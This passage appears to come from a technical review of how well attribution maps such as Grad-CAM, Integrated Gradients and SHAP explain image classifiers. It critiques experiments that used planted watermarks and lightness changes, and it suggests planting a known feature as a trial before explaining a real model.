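In a second study, the same researchers changed the lightness of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. One group of networks trained on photographs with half of the animals darkened and half of the vehicles brightened. Their performance fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer depended on the class. Two other groups trained on photographs with class-neutral changes or normal lightness. The photographs stored lightness separately from hue and saturation, so the researchers could measure how much attribution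 lightness received.

If the maps reflected what the networks had learned, the first group's maps should have given lightness more attribution in both dark and bright photographs. Only DeconvNet showed this effect, which was small and absent in the other two groups. The other methods gave lightness more attribution in brighter photographs and less in darker ones, whichever group they explained. This agrees with the inverted-colour experiment, because most of these methods depend directly on the input values.

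### Can a network use a watermark that tells it nothing?

Clark and colleagues conclude that the attributions are largely independent of the model. This assumes that the three groups of networks should have produced clearly different maps. But the networks in the two groups that had not learned to associate the watermark with dogs may still have responded to it.

By our definition, the networks trained without watermarks certainly used the watermark's pixels. Their performance fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when the researchers marked both classes equally, so the watermark must have changed some of their outputs. It fell further, to 0.85, when most of the marked images were dogs, which suggests that the watermark shifted these networks' outputs slightly toward cat. A map that highlighted the watermark was therefore correct for these networks, and their maps highlighted it most strongly.

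The networks trained on the equal mix are a harder case. A watermark covers part of the picture, so a good network might learn to subtract it, which would make the watermark a suppressor variable. These networks performed about equally well on all three test sets, but that doesn't prove their outputs stayed the same for each image.

Suppose the scores follow a Gaussian distribution within each class, and the watermark changes each image's score by a random amount. If the standard deviation of these changes were about a third of the spread within a class, performance would fall from 0.892 without watermarks to 0.886 with the equal mix, which are the values in the study. A change in the same direction for every image would have to be much smaller. A shift of half the spread would have moved performance on the test set with mostly marked dogs to about 0.92 or 0.84, depending on its direction,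 but the measured value was 0.887.

Ignoring the signs of the attribution scores can also hide a difference between the networks. For example, both pixels of a two-pixel watermark might add 2 to the score for dogs in a network that relies on the watermark, while in a network that cancels it, one might add 2 and the other subtract 2. The total effect is 4 in the first network and 0 in the second, but the average absolute attribution is 2 in both. Signed maps might therefore have separated the networks better.

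The pairs of images with and without watermarks would allow a more direct test. For each pair, we could measure how much the output changes and compare this with the attribution on the watermark. For Integrated Gradients, the same image without the watermark would be a suitable baseline. Every pixel outside the watermark would then get a score of zero, and the scores inside would add up to the change in the output.

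The practical warning still holds despite these objections, because people usually look at absolute scores and could not have used such maps to tell which networks had learned the shortcut. But the objections weaken the claim that the attributions hardly depend on the model, since all three groups may have used the watermark in different ways. The inverted colours are better evidence that input values can dominate a map.

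### From artificial cases to ordinary models

A failure on an artificial case disproves the claim that a method is always reliable. To judge whether the failure will happen elsewhere, we need to know its cause. Grad-CAM always gives each feature map a single weight, so it can credit the wrong position whenever later layers treat positions differently. This can happen without the disconnected weights, which only make the error easy to prove.

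Success is harder to generalise, as Siegel and colleagues showed with rankings that reversed between photographs and brain scans. When Kim and colleagues replaced their black backgrounds with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst result fell far below the threshold for success, even for the simple rules. Clark and colleagues add that planted features usually stand out, so a method that merely highlights conspicuous things will score too well in a benchmark. Zhou and colleagues saw a hint of this with SHAP, which was better at finding more visible watermarks, although in practice we need the most help with the features that are hardest to see.

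They advise doing a trial run before explaining a model that matters. We would plant a feature in our own data, train a network that has to use it, and check whether the attribution method we plan to use finds it. This tests the method on the same kind of images and the same architecture as the real model, though the real model may rely on a feature less conspicuous than the planted one.

Testing the correlation check requires a feature that is associated with the class but the network can't use. We could place the same class-dependent pattern in the upper and lower halves of every image and disconnect the lower half from the network, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues did with part of their images. The class-mean difference would show both patterns. If each pattern averages zero, a map that correctly marked only the upper one would have a correlation of 0.71 with the class-mean difference, while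 a map that wrongly marked the lower one as well would have a correlation of 1.00.
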